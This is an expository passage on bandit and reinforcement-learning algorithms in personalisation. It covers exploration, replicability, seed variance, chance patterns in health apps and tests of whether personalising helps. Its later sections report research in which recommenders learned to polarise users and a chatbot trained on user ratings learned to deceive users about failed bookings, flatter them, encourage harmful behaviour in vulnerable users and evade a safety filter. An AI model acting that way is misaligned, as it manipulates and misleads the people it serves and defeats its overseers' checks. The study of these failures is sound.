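Algorithms that produce more replicable results may earn less reward. Zhang and colleagues simulated trials with 1,000 users and 50 decisions each, in which the outcome depended partly on how many messages a user had recently received. Epsilon-greedy earned an average reward of 0.46, softmax earned 0.213, and sending messages at random would have earned 0.049. But the results varied more between trials with epsilon-greedy, with a variance 14 times higher than with softmax. A standard 95% confidence interval contained the true average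 in only 23% of the epsilon-greedy trials, compared with 94% of the softmax trials. With 100 users per trial, the figure for epsilon-greedy was 61%, so its confidence intervals were less reliable in the larger trials.

The difference almost vanished in a second simulation, based on data from an Oralytics pilot. The two rules earned about the same reward and varied by about the same amount, and both gave accurate confidence intervals. An algorithm that fails the definition can therefore behave well with some groups of users, but designers may not know beforehand whether their users are one of those groups.

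### Too little exploration

Exploration can also keep an unlucky early result from having a permanent effect. Say users like item A 60% of the time and item B 50% of the time. The agent tries each item once, then, without further exploration, always shows the one with the higher average. The probability that the first user dislikes A and the other likes B is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In that case the agent shows the worse item forever, as in the earlier example with two messages.

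The agent gets stuck on B in more than 20% of runs. If both items fail at first and the agent breaks ties at random, it permanently favours whichever succeeds first, which is B in another 9% of runs. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 would avoid getting stuck, because it would keep showing A at least 5% of the time. After 1,000 choices it would have tried A about 50 times and would probably have learned that A sometimes succeeds.

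Starting with more data lowers the risk of getting stuck on a worse option but doesn't remove it. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that agents which always, or nearly always, choose the option that looks best can still get stuck after many initial tries. The proof also covers people who choose for themselves after seeing how others fared. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) extended this to people who make several choices each, such as users who try a few prompts on an AI model and share what worked. Each person has some reason to experiment, because a discovery on the first try helps with the next. But in every case the theorem covers, there is some chance that the group gives up on the better option after a limited number of tries. A platform therefore cannot rely on its users to do all the exploring.

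Some problems are easy enough that an agent can manage without deliberate exploration. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, identified exactly which ones, among problems with a finite set of possible reward patterns. The agent can get stuck on a worse action if learning that action's true reward doesn't rule out that it is the best one. In the example above, knowing that B succeeds 50% of the time doesn't rule out that A succeeds only 40% of the time. But if the agent knew in advance that the two rates added up to 110%, learning B's rate would tell it that A succeeds 60% of the time, and it would switch to A.

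Differences between users can help in the same way. An agent with a linear model may show A to some people and B to others because their contexts differ, and so learn about both. Slivkins and colleagues found that an agent without deliberate exploration succeeds in such a setting if the contexts are diverse enough, but may fail otherwise. They also note that the chance of getting stuck can be very small.

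### A seller who stops learning

Economists studied permanent mistakes of this kind long before recommender systems existed. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considered a seller who does not know how customers will respond to different prices. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) explains Rothschild's result that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never find out. Testing another price costs money now, and the benefit comes later, when the seller values it less, so at some point it can be sensible to stop testing and accept the uncertainty. Andrew McLennan, who extended the result in 1984, called this outcome incomplete learning.

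Harrison and colleagues give an example of how learning can stop. A seller knows that the chance of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, but not which. If the seller considers the second formula twice as likely as the first, the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer is 1. Both formulas give a 0.5 chance of a sale at that price, so the sales contain no information about which is right, and the seller goes on charging 1 forever. If the first formula is right, the best price is 0.78, which would bring in 9% more. If the second is right, it is 1.33, which would bring in 7% more.

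A seller who always maximises expected profit on the next sale can drift towards this price from other starting beliefs. The seller makes no random choices, so the only randomness is in who buys. Harrison and colleagues proved that if the seller avoids prices at which the two formulas nearly agree, the seller's beliefs will instead approach the truth exponentially fast.

### When random learners agree

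If one action is clearly best, users' preferences stay the same and the agent explores enough, separate runs come to favour the same action. In the example with 60% and 50% success rates, an agent that has tried each item 100 times has about an 8% chance of ranking them wrongly. After 1,000 tries of each, the chance is about three in a million, so two such agents will almost certainly agree on which item is better, even if they showed the items in completely different orders.

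Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that a gradient bandit, which chooses at random throughout, converges to the best action even if its step size stays constant. The probability of any action cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of decisions so far. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent never entirely stops trying any action and can always recover from a bad start. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to every constant step size. Cross's learning rule has no such lower limit on the probabilities, so it can settle on the wrong action.

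Two agents that would eventually converge may still differ widely at the end of a trial as short as HeartSteps. The proofs also make the strong assumption that preferences are stable. Within these limits, they show that random choices need not drive separate runs further and further apart.

### Variation without dice

Runs can differ even when the program makes no random choices, because users respond differently. Suppose an app uses the upper confidence bound rule with α at 1 and has not yet sent message A or message B. Both have a score of 1, and the app breaks ties in favour of A, so it sends A first. If the user taps A, its score rises to 1.21 and the app sends A again. If the user ignores it, its score falls to 0.71 and the app sends B next. With a tap rate of 40% for A, the second message is therefore A in 40% of runs and B in 60%.

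*Replicability is Asymptotically Free in Multi-armed Bandits* (Komiyama, Ito and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that uses a bandit algorithm to choose which items to show visitors for rating. Even if another team used the same algorithm with similar visitors, slightly different early ratings could change which items the algorithm shows later.

An observer who has the program but not the record of past reactions cannot be sure even of the second action. Yet Kalvit and Zeevi showed that the share of times the rule chooses each action approaches a fixed value as the run gets longer. The order of actions still varies, but for many purposes an observer wants to know the proportions.

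### What sharing a random seed assumes

*Replicable Bandits* (Esfandiari, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard. Two runs must take exactly the same sequence of actions, with probability at least 1 − ρ, even though the users' reactions differ. The runs must share a random seed, the number that determines every "random" choice a program makes.

An agent that always shows the same item easily meets this standard, but it may earn very little reward. Esfandiari and colleagues' algorithm divides the run into batches. Within a batch, it takes every remaining action the same number of times, so users' reactions can change the sequence only when a batch ends. At that point it drops the actions that have fallen too far behind the best one.

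The cut-off for dropping an action is random. This makes the algorithm more predictable, but only because the runs share a random seed and so use the same cut-off. In a simplified example, two runs estimate an action's average reward as 0.39 and 0.41. With a fixed cut-off of 0.40, one run would drop the action and the other would keep it. If both runs instead use the same cut-off, drawn at random from between 0.3 and 0.5, they disagree only 10% of the time. They would disagree more often if each drew its own cut-off.

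The extra caution requires more exploration. Esfandiari and colleagues prove a limit on lost reward that is larger by a factor of K²/ρ², where K is the number of actions and ρ is the chance of a mismatch. With two actions and a 10% chance of a mismatch, that factor is 400. Komiyama and colleagues later found algorithms that add a separate loss to the ordinary one instead of multiplying it. This added loss grows much more slowly than the ordinary loss, so it becomes negligible over a long enough run, although a short health trial might end before then.

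Esfandiari and colleagues justify the shared seed on the grounds that the designer controls it. That is reasonable for a laboratory repeating its own experiment. Zhang and colleagues object that Esfandiari and colleagues' definition covers only repetitions that use the same seed. Their own definition lets each run make its own random choices and requires only that the policies be similar. The theorems of Esfandiari and colleagues also assume that each action's rewards follow a fixed distribution, so they do not cover users who change during the run.

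Even the designer could not write down the sequence of actions before the first run, because it depends on the unknown average rewards. Esfandiari and colleagues describe replicable algorithms as predictable, but the guarantee only lets us forecast the second run from the first.

### Seeds in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning stores the policy or the value estimates in a neural network. The random seed usually determines the network's initial weights as well as the agent's random actions. Agents with different initial weights act differently, so they learn from different data.

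Henderson, Islam and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same policy-gradient program and settings, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). There are 126 possible splits, and some will show a larger difference than others. But as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes, every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, so luck could have decided some published comparisons.

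The problem persists in recent measurements, and its size depends heavily on the task. *CRAX* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of eight simulated tasks. The margin of error averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

Training results may not show which run will do well afterwards. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes agents trained to reach assigned goals using the same program and environment but different random seeds. Their success rates in the final test ranged from about 26% to 67%. One agent succeeded 46% of the time in training and 53% in the test, while another succeeded 39% of the time in training and 67% in the test.

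The random seed can even change the direction of a result. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of whether a system's reasoning is faithful to its actions, runs training three times with each of two rewards. With a reward for accuracy, a measure of behavioural dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in the three runs. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, so someone who saw only the second run would have drawn the opposite conclusion from someone who saw only the first or third. The differences between runs were larger than the difference between the two rewards.

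Initial weights and other random steps in training can also produce noticeable differences, even without exploration. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) covers agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and never explore while learning. It describes the variation between seeds as small, with average variances of 0.0025 to 0.0043 depending on the environment. On a success scale from 0 to 1, these correspond to standard deviations of about 5 to 7 percentage points.

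Some apparent variation also comes from the tests. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to training language models, Verma (2026) reports that a ranking based on 36 test examples changed when the test grew to 500. Separating real differences from noise also takes many runs. If success rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points between random seeds, a team needs about 100 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement. Few teams could afford that with a large language model.

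Researchers can remove the randomness completely in a simulator. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes software for training simulated robots, reports that five runs with the same seed produced identical networks. With different seeds, the standard deviation of the final score was 7% of the mean. A team working with live users cannot repeat a run this way, because fixing the program's seed does not fix the users' reactions.

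These measurements come mostly from robots and other simulated tasks, so they are only a rough guide to personalisation. Target's bandit uses a linear formula with no random initial weights and no random choice of action, so the random seed can have little effect. Systems built on neural networks can vary more, but they don't always. One simulated recommender reached the same policy every time its designers retrained it.

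### Which kind of prediction randomness limits

Random exploration directly makes the next action harder to predict, and does so by design, as in HeartSteps. This unpredictability is easy to describe because the designers chose the rule that sets the odds.

Exploration contributes much less to the difficulty of predicting the learned policy. It can lead different runs to learn different policies when actions are nearly tied or the trial is short, but variation in users' reactions can do this even without random exploration. Too little exploration can also prevent the system from correcting a policy based on chance early results. Even in the two-step trial, anyone who knew the two effects could forecast that the app would send the second message to either 95% or 5% of users, with each outcome equally likely. The designers of a real system usually cannot make such a forecast because they do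 not know how people will react.

Random choice can only select a strategy from what the system is able to do. In a language model, chance can decide whether a rare kind of reply appears during training, but whether it then becomes more common depends mainly on the reward.

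## How much apparent adaptation to a person is chance?

HeartSteps learned separately for each user, so two people with identical habits could end up with different policies by chance. Chance could also make a policy look personal when the user reacted the same way to everything. Ghosh and colleagues plotted the app's estimate of how much a suggestion would help each user at each decision time. For one user, this estimate rose above zero in the first few days and stayed there. For another, it was mostly positive when the user's walking at that hour had recently been regular, and mostly negative when it had been irregular. Both graphs look like evidence that the app had learned something about the individual user.

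A steady pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because each night's forecast reuses all the earlier data. If someone tosses a fair coin once a day for 90 days, there is about a 42% chance that one side leads the running count on at least 90% of the days, counting a tied day for whichever side led the day before. Similarly, if the first few suggestions happened to arrive just before walks the user would have taken anyway, the estimated benefit can stay positive for weeks.

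### Rerunning the trial without the effect

Ghosh and colleagues first measured the visual impression by scoring each user on the share of days when the forecast was above zero. They counted a user's pattern as striking if the score was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

They then built a simulated copy of each user. They fitted HeartSteps' reward model to the user's data and set the effect of a suggestion to zero, so that the copy would walk equally far with or without one. The copy kept the user's real locations, temperatures and earlier step counts, as well as the variation in walking that the model could not explain. Only the count of recent messages changed, because it depends on what the app sends.

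The team ran the algorithm on each copy 500 times, with new random choices each time. A long walk that a user took one Tuesday afternoon appears in all 500 reruns, but it follows a suggestion in only some of them. Since suggestions have no effect on these copies, any striking pattern in the reruns is due to chance. A pattern that is much more common in the real data than in the reruns probably reflects how people reacted to the suggestions.

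A second score tested whether the forecast depended on one fact about the context. For location, the score was the share of days on which the forecast was higher away from home and work than at either. The copies for this test kept the general effect of suggestions and lost only the part that depended on location.

### What held up in HeartSteps

The table compares the real users with 500 simulated trials, each with one rerun per user. The number of users varies between tests because the team left out people with too few usable days for each test.

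| Pattern in the forecasts | Users tested | Striking patterns | Simulated trials without the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending helps, or doesn't, on nearly every day | 63 | 18 | About 20% had a more extreme count |
| Sending helps on nearly every day | 63 | 17 | All had fewer |
| Sending doesn't help on nearly every day | 63 | 1 | All had more |
| Effect depends on how irregular the user's walking is | 60 | 39 | All had fewer |
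| Effect depends on location | 12 | 7 | All had fewer |
| Effect depends on recent use of the app | 43 | 4 | Nearly all had at least as many |

The total of 18 could easily be luck, because the simulated trials reached similar totals. But those trials had fewer users for whom sending seemed to help and more for whom it seemed not to. One likely reason is that HeartSteps' correction for over-messaging pushes the forecast below zero when the true benefit is zero. The 17 users for whom sending seemed to help are therefore good evidence of a real effect, as none of the 500 simulated trials had that many. Ghosh and colleagues describe their work as exploratory, and they split the total in two only after testing it as a whole. But running a second test is unlikely to explain a result this extreme. The count also stayed higher than in every simulated trial when they varied the cut-offs, whereas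 the result for the total changed.

They also compared each of the 18 users with that user's own reruns. For 13 users, the reruns rarely or never produced a score as extreme as the real one, so their patterns were unlikely to be chance. The user whose forecast stayed above zero had a score of 1, which never occurred in 500 reruns. The other five patterns could have been chance, and no one could have told them apart from the 13 by looking at the graphs alone.

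The app had mostly learned that suggestions helped more when the user's walking at that hour had been regular, and when the user was at home or at work. The location result is based on only 12 people, because few users split their time evenly enough to test it.

The designers had also expected recent use of the app to matter, but all four striking patterns could have been chance. For one of these users, the forecast was higher after low app use on 96% of the days counted. Anyone who saw only that user's graph would probably have concluded that the app had learned something about the user.

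### What the check assumes

"Chance" here means only the algorithm's random choices. The reruns treat the users as fixed, so they do not show whether another group of people would produce the same patterns. Zhang and colleagues showed that some algorithms learn different policies from different samples of the same population.

The method also assumes that HeartSteps' model of the reward is correct and that each user's reactions stay the same throughout. The second assumption is doubtful, because users' responses faded in the first HeartSteps trial. The team kept the unexplained ups and downs in their original order partly to preserve such changes. The method also keeps the copies' context fixed, although a suggestion in the real trial might have changed the next day's context by making the user walk more.

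The reruns used the algorithm as its designers intended. In the real trial, sensor data sometimes arrived too late for the nightly update, and the formula for the sending probability changed partway through for a few users.

The method needs an algorithm that chooses at random. It would not work without changes on Target's carousel bandit, which makes no random choices.

### The same check on a toothbrushing app

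*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the check on Oralytics, an app that decided twice a day whether to send a prompt about toothbrushing. The trial enrolled 79 people for 70 days each between September 2023 and July 2024, and the analysis covers the 72 whose data the system saved correctly. Unlike HeartSteps, Oralytics learned one policy from everybody's data, so the researchers tested 16 contexts instead of individual users. Their simulation also generated new brushing times in each rerun, so it included chance variation in people's behaviour as well as in the algorithm's choices.

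The paper highlights three contexts. In the evening, the algorithm learned that a prompt helped people who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. In the morning, it learned that a prompt did not help people who had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. Both results stood out from reruns in which prompts had no effect. The third context was also in the morning, with poor brushing, more prompts and no use of the app. The estimated benefit rose during the trial and looked convincing, but the no-effect reruns produced very similar curves.

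Trella and colleagues also simulated the trial with a separate learner for each person. Even with 140 decisions per person, this did not improve average brushing time, which was 69.4 seconds compared with 69.7 seconds under the shared policy. However, the simulation assumed that a prompt never directly reduces brushing, which removes one reason for treating people differently.

### A personal policy or one good message?

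Even a real effect may not justify a personal policy. If a suggestion adds 300 steps for one user and 50 for another, the app should send it to both. Personalisation increases the reward only if the best action differs between people. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, define the gain as

gain = max_π E[r(X, π(X))] − max_a E[r(X, a)]

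where r(x, a) is the average reward of action *a* for people with context *x*. The first term is the reward of the best policy that can use the context. The second is the reward from giving everyone the best single action.

Many tests compare a personal policy with random messages, which can make personalisation look useful when it isn't. Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack simulated five messages with response rates evenly spaced from 17% to 23%. Every user had the same preferences, so the true gain from personalisation was zero. A policy that chose a message for each user still beat random choice by 11.6%, because it mostly avoided the weaker messages. That works out to a response rate of about 22.3%, whereas sending everyone the best message would have achieved 23%.

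The best message is hard to identify. In 31% of the simulated runs, the message that did best in the learning data was not the one that did best in the test data. Suppose a team sends everyone the second-best message, which has a rate of 21.5%. A per-user policy with a rate of 22.3% would then look almost 4% better because it spread its choices over several messages instead of relying on one wrong one. Lee and colleagues call this benefit robustness, but the team might attribute it to knowledge of each user.

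Their method can also detect real personalisation. When they simulated five groups of users, with each group preferring a different message, the per-user policy got twice as much reward as random choice, while the best single message did no better than random.

On Thumbtack's real notifications, only the per-user policy beat random choice, and its estimated gain over the best single message was about zero. There was too little data to settle the question. In a later live test, the overall business result did not improve. The team attributes this to the messages being too similar for the users who produced most of the conversions. In one segment where the messages did differ, matching them to users raised the result by 43% over random assignment, but the team calls this finding exploratory because it concerns a single subgroup.

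The same problem affects PEARL, the trial inside the Fitbit app. Lee and colleagues included 7,711 people in the final analysis and report that average daily steps rose in the first month by 676 in the group with the learning agent and by 467 in the group with random messages. The difference of 209 steps shows that learning helped. But no group received the single best message every day, so the agent may have gained by finding messages that worked well for most people. The DIAMANTE trial, described in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, similarly compared adaptive text messages with random ones and with a weekly message about mood, in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression.

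Li and Brunskill's test uses past data to estimate whether personalising works better than treating everyone the same way. It repeatedly divides the data into six parts, uses some to find the best rule for choosing each person's action and the best single action for everyone, and compares the two on data that played no part in choosing them. The test showed no significant benefit from personalising treatment for chronic depression with a drug, psychotherapy or both. For 199,517 students on online courses, the estimated gain from personalising messages designed to help them finish was 0.18 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.26. Personalising jokes had a clear benefit. Choosing among ten jokes for each of 48,447 people raised the average rating by 0.13 out of 5, compared with giving everyone the most popular joke.

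The results may differ because the joke policy used each person's ratings of 90 other jokes, whereas the course analysis used six facts about each student. A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that personalisation is useless, since a policy with better information might still produce a benefit.

Simpler checks gave less stable results. One common method learns the policies on a random half of the data and tests them on the other half. When this was repeated with different splits, it showed a significant benefit in 8% of attempts for depression and 5% for the courses. It also missed a benefit in 11% of attempts on job-training data that the researchers had altered to make personalisation worthwhile. An analyst who split the data only once could therefore find a benefit from personalisation, or miss one, by chance.

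A learning agent's total reward also varies from run to run, so *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting a simulator to the trial's data and using it to estimate the average reward an algorithm would earn. This estimate can help show whether a bandit reliably beats a simpler policy.

### Explaining a decision to the person it affected

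Under the protocol for the second HeartSteps trial, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, a participant who responds well should get more suggestions. A run of luck or a more certain estimate can also raise the probability of sending one, so an increase in suggestions is not conclusive evidence that a participant has been responding well.

A single suggestion may have no personal reason behind it, because the app sometimes sent one even when its forecast was below zero.

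A longer pattern is easier to explain, but explaining what the program did is different from explaining the person. Anyone with the log can check the statement "The app sent you fewer suggestions at irregular hours because it estimated that they helped you less." The claim that suggestions do help the user less at irregular hours needs further evidence, such as a comparison with reruns in which the effect is absent. For the user whose forecast was higher after days of low app use, an explanation of the program would be accurate, but an explanation of the user would have no good support.

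In a pooled system, the explanation for a decision about one person rests mostly on other people's data. By the end of the Oralytics trial, each participant had supplied between 1% and 2% of the data behind the policy. A participant who received a prompt after a week of poor brushing could learn from the explanation that prompts had seemed to help people in that situation, but not that prompts had helped them personally.

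Users cannot run these checks themselves, because a rerun requires the algorithm and the full record of contexts, actions and rewards. Ghosh and colleagues published their code, but the trial's data policies barred them from releasing the participants' data.

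## What strategies have these systems learned that nobody wrote?

An agent's reward depends on how a person reacts, and the reaction depends on what that person believes, feels and knows at the time. The agent can therefore get more reward by choosing actions that suit the user better, or by changing the user so that they react better to its actions.

For example, a travel assistant gets a thumbs-up for booking the right flight. It also gets one if the booking fails but the user believes it succeeded when they rate it. The reward is the same in both cases because it comes from the user's rating, not from whether the flight was booked. If random sampling sometimes produces a false confirmation and users rate it highly, training will make false confirmations more common, even without any plan to deceive.

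### The route through the user

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first posted in 2021) describes this possibility with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. At each step, the state is a record of what the system has shown and what the user has clicked, and the recommender uses it to pick an item. One arrow runs from the item to the next state, because that state records the item and whether the user clicked it. Another runs from the states to the reward.

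So far the diagram leaves out the user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records of them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

The diagram therefore needs another variable, θ, for the interests and opinions that the records don't capture. One arrow runs from θ to the next state, because opinions affect clicks. Another runs from the recommended item to the next θ, because what people read can change their opinions. A recommendation can now affect the reward by two routes:

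recommendation → click → reward

recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → later reward

Designers want the agent to use the first route. Kasirzadeh and Evans call use of the second "user tampering". They define it as learnable if the agent could raise its expected reward by influencing θ. An agent exploits it if, in at least one state, its policy makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions. User tampering can be learnable without being exploited, because an agent may never learn to use the opportunity.

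Applying the second definition requires a comparison much like the HeartSteps reruns in which suggestions had no effect. But a company cannot stop its recommendations from affecting real readers, so it could make the comparison only in a simulator.

User tampering also does not change the reward formula. A click still counts as 1, but the user has become more likely to click. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain that this rules out several remedies proposed for agents that corrupt their own reward formula. Those remedies require that the hidden variable, here the user's opinions, not affect what the agent observes next. But a recommender has to observe clicks to learn, and clicks depend on those opinions.

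One remedy that might still work is to estimate the user's tastes at the start and reward the agent for the clicks those tastes predict, instead of the clicks it gets. The agent would then gain nothing by changing the user's tastes. However, a user who became interested in politics independently would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes.

### Profiling, then polarising

To see whether an ordinary learner would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five types of user, with these initial probabilities of clicking:

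| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

They also built in a rule that posts from the opposing side polarise people. Each time a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, that user became more likely to click on left-wing posts, up to a probability of 0.75. Left-wing posts had the same effect on right-wing users, making them more likely to click on right-wing posts. The rule greatly simplifies a 2018 finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

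Because of the rule, a recommender can get more clicks overall by showing people some posts they dislike. If it shows a strong-left user 30 left-wing posts without polarising them, the expected total is 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose that eight right-wing posts (an invented number) are enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts to 0.75. Those eight posts bring only 0.8 clicks, but the remaining 22 bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A bandit that counted only the next click would not favour this strategy, because a right-wing post is always less likely to get that click than a left-wing one.

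The agent was trained with Q-learning. It observed only how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked, not the click probabilities or the type of user. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the learned policy 10,000 times on each type of user. With left-wing users, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, and the clicks on these indicated the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which polarised the user. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts and collected the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom the rule did not affect, got posts that matched their existing preferences.

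The agent followed the same three phases with partisan users whose click rates it had not encountered in training. Kasirzadeh and Evans also retrained the agent several times, and it consistently learned this policy with small variations. Random exploration therefore had little effect on which policy it learned.

The policy earned about the same reward as a much simpler one, which recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck to the source with the best average so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this as a further reason for concern, since the agent kept learning to polarise people even though a safer policy did about as well. The comparison is imperfect, because about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side, so the simple policy also polarised users slightly by accident.

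The simulation shows that if a polarising effect exists, a standard learner can find and use it from clicks alone, without storing any description of people's opinions. However, the designers built this effect into the simulation, and without it the learner would have had nothing to exploit. The simulation therefore cannot show whether real readers react this way, or strongly enough to matter. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it is highly abstract.

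### A chatbot that learned from thumbs-up

A language model can influence a user in far more ways than a system that only chooses among three news sources. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, on ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case.

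In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the especially well-rated replies more likely and the especially badly rated ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated model. The team chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
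|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a ticket, with a hidden error | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, ignore the error or discourage the booking |
| Advice about a harmful step, such as trying smoking | A harmful choice that felt good at first | Omit the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
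| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This surprised the team, because the model explored only through the ordinary randomness of its replies. They suggest that the method was good at picking up subtle differences among the early, mostly harmless replies. A slightly more encouraging reply got a better rating, so the next round started from a slightly more encouraging model.

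These conversations contained only one or two model replies, compared with 30 recommendations in the earlier simulation. An agent can benefit from influencing someone without planning far ahead if the influence takes effect before the person gives the rating. The team also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect better ones to make manipulation more effective. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

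### Two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, since many real people would rate a difficult truth above encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. Users whose background text implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while those whose text implied that they were independent did not.

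Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could learn this from other differences between the groups, so the text did not have to describe anyone as gullible.

A made-up example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve of 90% of harmful advice and 30% of sound advice, while other users approve of 10% and 80%. If the model gives everyone sound advice, its average approval is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 79.0%. If it gives everyone harmful advice, the average is 11.6%. Approval is highest, at 80.2%, if it gives harmful advice only to the vulnerable group. A company that watched only the average would see satisfaction rise by about one percentage point.

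Useful personalisation also requires choosing different replies for different contexts. Williams and colleagues compare the harmful version to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue. Here the cue is the kind of user, and they point out that an assistant's stored memory could provide it.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that psychological manipulation is a real risk of personalisation, but a manageable one if the same safety constraints apply to every user. The trained chatbot kept to such constraints with 98% of users but not with the other 2%, which shows how hard they can be to enforce.

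### What happened when the team tried to stop it

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. The team tried different instructions and thresholds, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who gave up might never learn about the error, and the filter had more trouble detecting this kind of harm.

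In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline cases that had passed. The remaining ratings still contained the pattern that favoured openly harmful conversations.

Standard tests also missed much of the problem. The team had expected general tests to detect the harmful habits, because these often spread from one setting to another, but the trained models often scored no worse than the original on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained and original models' scores did not differ. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but the model still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

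Asking the model to write out its reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either. The model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, although it had not written out reasoning during training. Williams and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### Steering real people in the laboratory

All the people in these experiments were simulated, and real people might be harder to influence. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained agents to steer human volunteers in three simple tasks. They rewarded these agents, which they called adversaries, directly for steering people. Their experiments therefore show what tactics an agent can find when it is rewarded for influencing people, but they cannot show that a reward for clicks or ratings would lead to manipulation.

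Training an adversary on people would have taken too many trials, so the team fitted a neural network to the choices of earlier volunteers to predict how a person would respond. The team then trained the adversary on this model and tested it on new people.

In the first task, people chose 100 times between two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice paid out. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay, aiming to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply make the target pay more often. The 157 volunteers still chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. Against the model it had trained on, the adversary reached 76.4%.

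The adversary assigned rewards to the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the person was likely to miss them. It typically began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the person was choosing the target consistently, the adversary rewarded it less often and used up the other square's rewards while the person wasn't choosing that square. Some people tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward, so the adversary placed the other square's next reward just after they had left. The researchers had specified the goal and the budget of 25 rewards, but none of these tactics.

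In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. People made 11.7 errors on average with its order and 9.5 with a random order, a small but statistically significant difference. This adversary had no information about how each person was responding, so it could not adapt to them.

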